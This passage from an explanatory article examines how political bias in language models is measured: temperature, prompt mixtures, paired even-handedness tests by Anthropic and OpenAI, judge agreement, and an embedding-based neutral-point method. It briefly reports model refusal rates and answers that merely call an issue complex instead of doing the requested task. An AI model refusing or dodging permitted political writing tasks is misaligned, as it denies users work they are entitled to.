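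|---|---|---|
| Average score, first wording | +0.10 | +1 |
| Average score, second wording | -0.10 | -1 |
| Variance under a fixed wording | 0.99 | 0 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |

A tester who uses only the first wording at temperature zero will get the same answer every time and may conclude that the model has a firm view. The uncertainty appears only when the tester also tries the second wording.

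Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and found that the measured differences between political roles shrank steadily as it rose. The effect was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models, possibly because post-training had left Gemma overconfident at any temperature. The researchers recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it maximises the differences between roles, but their own results contradict this. A better reason is that a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged and doesn't exaggerate its sensitivity to the prompt.

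### Whether an average describes anything a user meets

Users receive individual answers, so an average score can misrepresent what they see. If a model scores -1 in one language and +1 in another, its average of zero doesn't describe the answers that speakers of either language get.

The average also depends on the tester's mixture of prompts. In this study, Slovenian counts as much as English, and one of the five introductions is the safety-filter instruction described earlier, which few users would write. That instruction raised the social coordinate by up to 3.12 points in the chat version, so the number of prompts that include it matters. The paper gives conflicting figures for this. It says that half of the 300 prompts had no introduction, which would leave about 30 for each of the five, but also that each of the six options, including no introduction, appeared about 50 times. A shift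 of 3.12 points would move the average by 0.31 points with 30 such prompts and by 0.52 with 50.

A large sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix of prompts. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 300 prompts has a standard error of only 1/√300 ≈ 0.06 points. But that standard error applies to the tester's own mix of prompts, and a mix closer to ordinary use could have a different average.

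Researchers could weight prompts by how often people send similar ones, but good data on this are scarce. Chalkidis collected real prompts from public chat logs. Among those asking for an opinion on immigration, 44 took a restrictive standpoint, 10 an expansive one and 43 neither, which is quite different from a test with equal numbers of each. However, Chalkidis doesn't consider the logs representative, and they contained only four prompts on the recent conflict with Iran. Until better data exist, averages are most useful for comparing models on the same mixture of prompts.

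### The same task from opposing sides

The paired requests in Anthropic's test cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low grade. The judge separately records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, because a model can write a one-sided essay for each side and still be even-handed. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests, compared with 31% and 9% for Llama 4 Maverick.

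Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases. If both judges passed about 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.56.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains some of the disagreement between the judges. On a sample of 250 prompts, their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one only called the issue complex and didn't do the task, while Claude gave such pairs a failing grade.

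The rubric may have caused this. *Clash of Languages* prints a version that closely follows Anthropic's. It instructs the judge to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but its three grades refer only to whether the model helped or declined. A strong essay paired with a weak one could therefore pass if the judge concentrates on the grades but fail if it concentrates on quality.

A percentage for even-handedness doesn't show which side got the worse answer. In its own version of the test, *Clash of Languages* graded 12,318 pairs in 16 languages, and 14.5% were uneven. The "pro" side was treated better 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest rates of even-handedness, between 60% and 75%, and every model did worst on these three topics. The "pro" requests supported "gender policies", "migration flows" and "environmental policies". Most readers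 would probably take these for progressive causes, but the phrases are vague, and "gender policies" could also describe those of a conservative government.

### Five versions of a political question

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative and two emotionally charged. On the US border, the charged questions speak of "racist border militarization" and of a country "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, the judge model, scores each answer for five kinds of bias:

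- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when there are several legitimate views and the user hasn't requested a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported overall bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so comparing a model's score with theirs is more informative than comparing it with zero.

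Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones, but this doesn't prove that the models follow liberal users more readily, because the questions also differ in subject. In the border example, the mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border.

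### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic and OpenAI both graded their own products, and each chose the topics, wrote the rubric and used its own model as the judge. The scores may therefore be affected by self-preference, discussed earlier. The companies also train their models towards the standard they test, so high scores could partly reflect practice on similar prompts. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for discussing politics so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. Both companies also have an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its scores while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

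In Anthropic's favour, it ranked two competitors slightly above its own models and released its prompts and grading instructions. Others can therefore repeat the test, as *Clash of Languages* did with new prompts and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge:

| Developer | Anthropic, 2025 | *Clash of Languages*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3 Flash: 99.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4 Fast: 89.9% |
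| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95%, Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 81.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.4 mini: 83.7% |

Google and xAI are ahead in both columns, but Anthropic and OpenAI switch order. The later test used different models and mostly non-English prompts, so Claude's lower score there isn't evidence that Anthropic inflated its own result.

### Equal treatment and political position

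Suppose a model writes equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage, but recommends the increase whenever a user asks what the government should do. It would pass a test of paired essays but look left-wing on a questionnaire. Another model might decline to give an opinion but write a convincing essay for only one side. It would look neutral on a measure of stated positions but fail the paired test.

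The two measures can diverge. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's comparison, at 97%, but it was the most economically left-wing of the 26 models to which Sakhawat and colleagues gave the PCT. These results are compatible because the even-handedness score describes how the model helps people who already have a side, while the PCT describes which answer it picks when it must choose.

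A test of equal treatment is a good basis for choosing a writing tool that people of all parties will use, but not for calling the tool centrist.

### A scale built from the model's own texts

*Clash of Languages* also locates a model's neutral texts without a questionnaire. For each combination of model, language and topic, which the paper calls a cell, the model writes ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral prompts. The 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics give 2,464 cells and about 74,000 texts. One kind of prompt is for a news article on climate change "supporting environmental policies", and the neutral version replaces "supporting" with a word such as "regarding".

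An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists, processes all 30 texts in a cell. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish the cell's ten texts for the position from the ten against it. For each neutral text, it calculates the probability p that the text belongs to the "for" group, and converts it into a score:

s = 2p − 1

A score of 0 puts the text midway between the two sides, and a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.6 towards the "for" side. The researchers calculated scores with three embedding models, standardised them and averaged them. They call the average for a cell its neutral point.

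This design doesn't rely on answer options, a questionnaire's zero point or a judge's interpretation of each text. But it can't show whether one model is further left than another. If all 30 of a model's texts moved equally far to the left, the neutral ones would still be in the same position relative to the other two groups.

The variation in the scores had the following sources:

| Source | Share of all variance |
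|---|---|
| Differences between texts within a cell | 88.0% |
| Language, alone and combined with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone and combined with language or topic | 1.4% |

The paper calls the last three rows the systematic variance, which is 12% of the total variance. Language terms make up 62% of this systematic variance, topic 26% and model terms 12%. The small model share doesn't show that models have similar politics, because each model is scored on a scale built from its own texts.

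Most of the language effect depends on the topic. On democracy, neutral texts in Arabic leaned furthest towards the "for" side and those in Japanese furthest towards the "against" side, relative to the average for that topic. On AI regulation, the Japanese texts leaned more towards "for" than the Arabic ones. A tester therefore can't correct for language by subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

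Each cell contained answers to ten different prompts, and 88% of the variation was within cells. When the researchers reran the neutral prompts for five models at a temperature of zero, that share hardly changed for those models (86.8%, down from 87.3%). They conclude that the variation within cells reflects the wording of the prompts. Much of it probably does, but some may be scoring error, because each classifier is trained on only 20 texts. Given one text from each side, the classifiers scored the "for" text higher about 79% of the time. Prompt effects common to all models explain at most 45.3% of the variation within cells.

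### How well the neutral point matches human judgement

Three people rated neutral texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings of individual texts correlated modestly with the classifier's scores (0.31 to 0.37). The two English raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.64. When the researchers averaged the ratings by topic, the correlations with the classifier rose to between 0.51 and 0.77.

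The topic averages are evidence that the method can compare topics within a language. They are weaker evidence for the main finding, which compares languages within a topic, because the correlations don't test whether the same people would see a difference between, say, the Greek and English texts on immigration.

The reliability of the scores also depends on how much they are averaged. Estimated reliability was 0.93 for each language and topic averaged over all models, but only 0.40 for a single model in one language on one topic. The method can therefore support a statement about Arabic texts on democracy across the 11 models, but hardly one about Claude's alone.

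The scale can also move when the neutral texts stay the same. Suppose that on some outside scale the "for" texts lie at +2, the neutral ones at 0 and the "against" texts at -2. If the model starts hedging its "against" texts, moving them to -1, the midpoint between the sides becomes +0.5. The unchanged neutral texts now appear to lean towards "against". The models hedged "against" texts more in every language, by 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale, so differences in hedging could explain some of the language effect.

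Translation is another possible cause. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once, and all the models received the same translations. To gauge the effect of word choice, the researchers compared near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". After a correction for sampling noise, changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284 units, more than changing the synonym (0.163) or the model (0.085). Only a second, independent translation could separate the effect of the language from that of the chosen words.

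### What a report should disclose

A reader can check a political label only if the tester publishes enough to reconstruct it:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, including system prompts and translations, and how often each version appeared |
| Model and access | The exact version, the date, the API or consumer product, and settings such as temperature, length limit, memory and web search |
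| Raw answers | Every answer, including blanks and repeated attempts |
| Codebook | The complete rules, and the version of any judge model |
| Refusals | The definition, the number for each model and their treatment in the score |
| Coder validation | A sample with human labels, and the error rates for each side and chatbot |
| Scoring rule | The direction and weight of each item, the meaning of zero and the cut-offs for labels |
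| Range | The results for each prompt, language and judge |

Researchers vary in how much of their material they publish. Debevc and colleagues have published their code and data. *Clash of Languages* includes its prompts and grading instructions, and its numerical results and code are planned for release. OpenAI's page on its test shows only a simplified version of the judge's instructions.

Version names need particular care. *Clash of Languages* identifies Claude Haiku 4.5 by a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, but lists one Mistral model as "mistral-large-latest". If Mistral gives that name to a newer model, someone who repeats the study will test a different model without noticing.

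Published records also make errors easier to correct. Eleven days after releasing its results, Anthropic corrected the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, and noted the change on the page.

Researchers should report the range across variants next to the average, because a confidence interval for the average alone can make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose 300 prompts give an average economic coordinate of -1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about -1.08 to -0.92, clearly left of zero. But if the results are normally distributed, 95% of individual prompts give coordinates between about -2.4 and +0.4, and about 8% of all prompts give coordinates right of zero.
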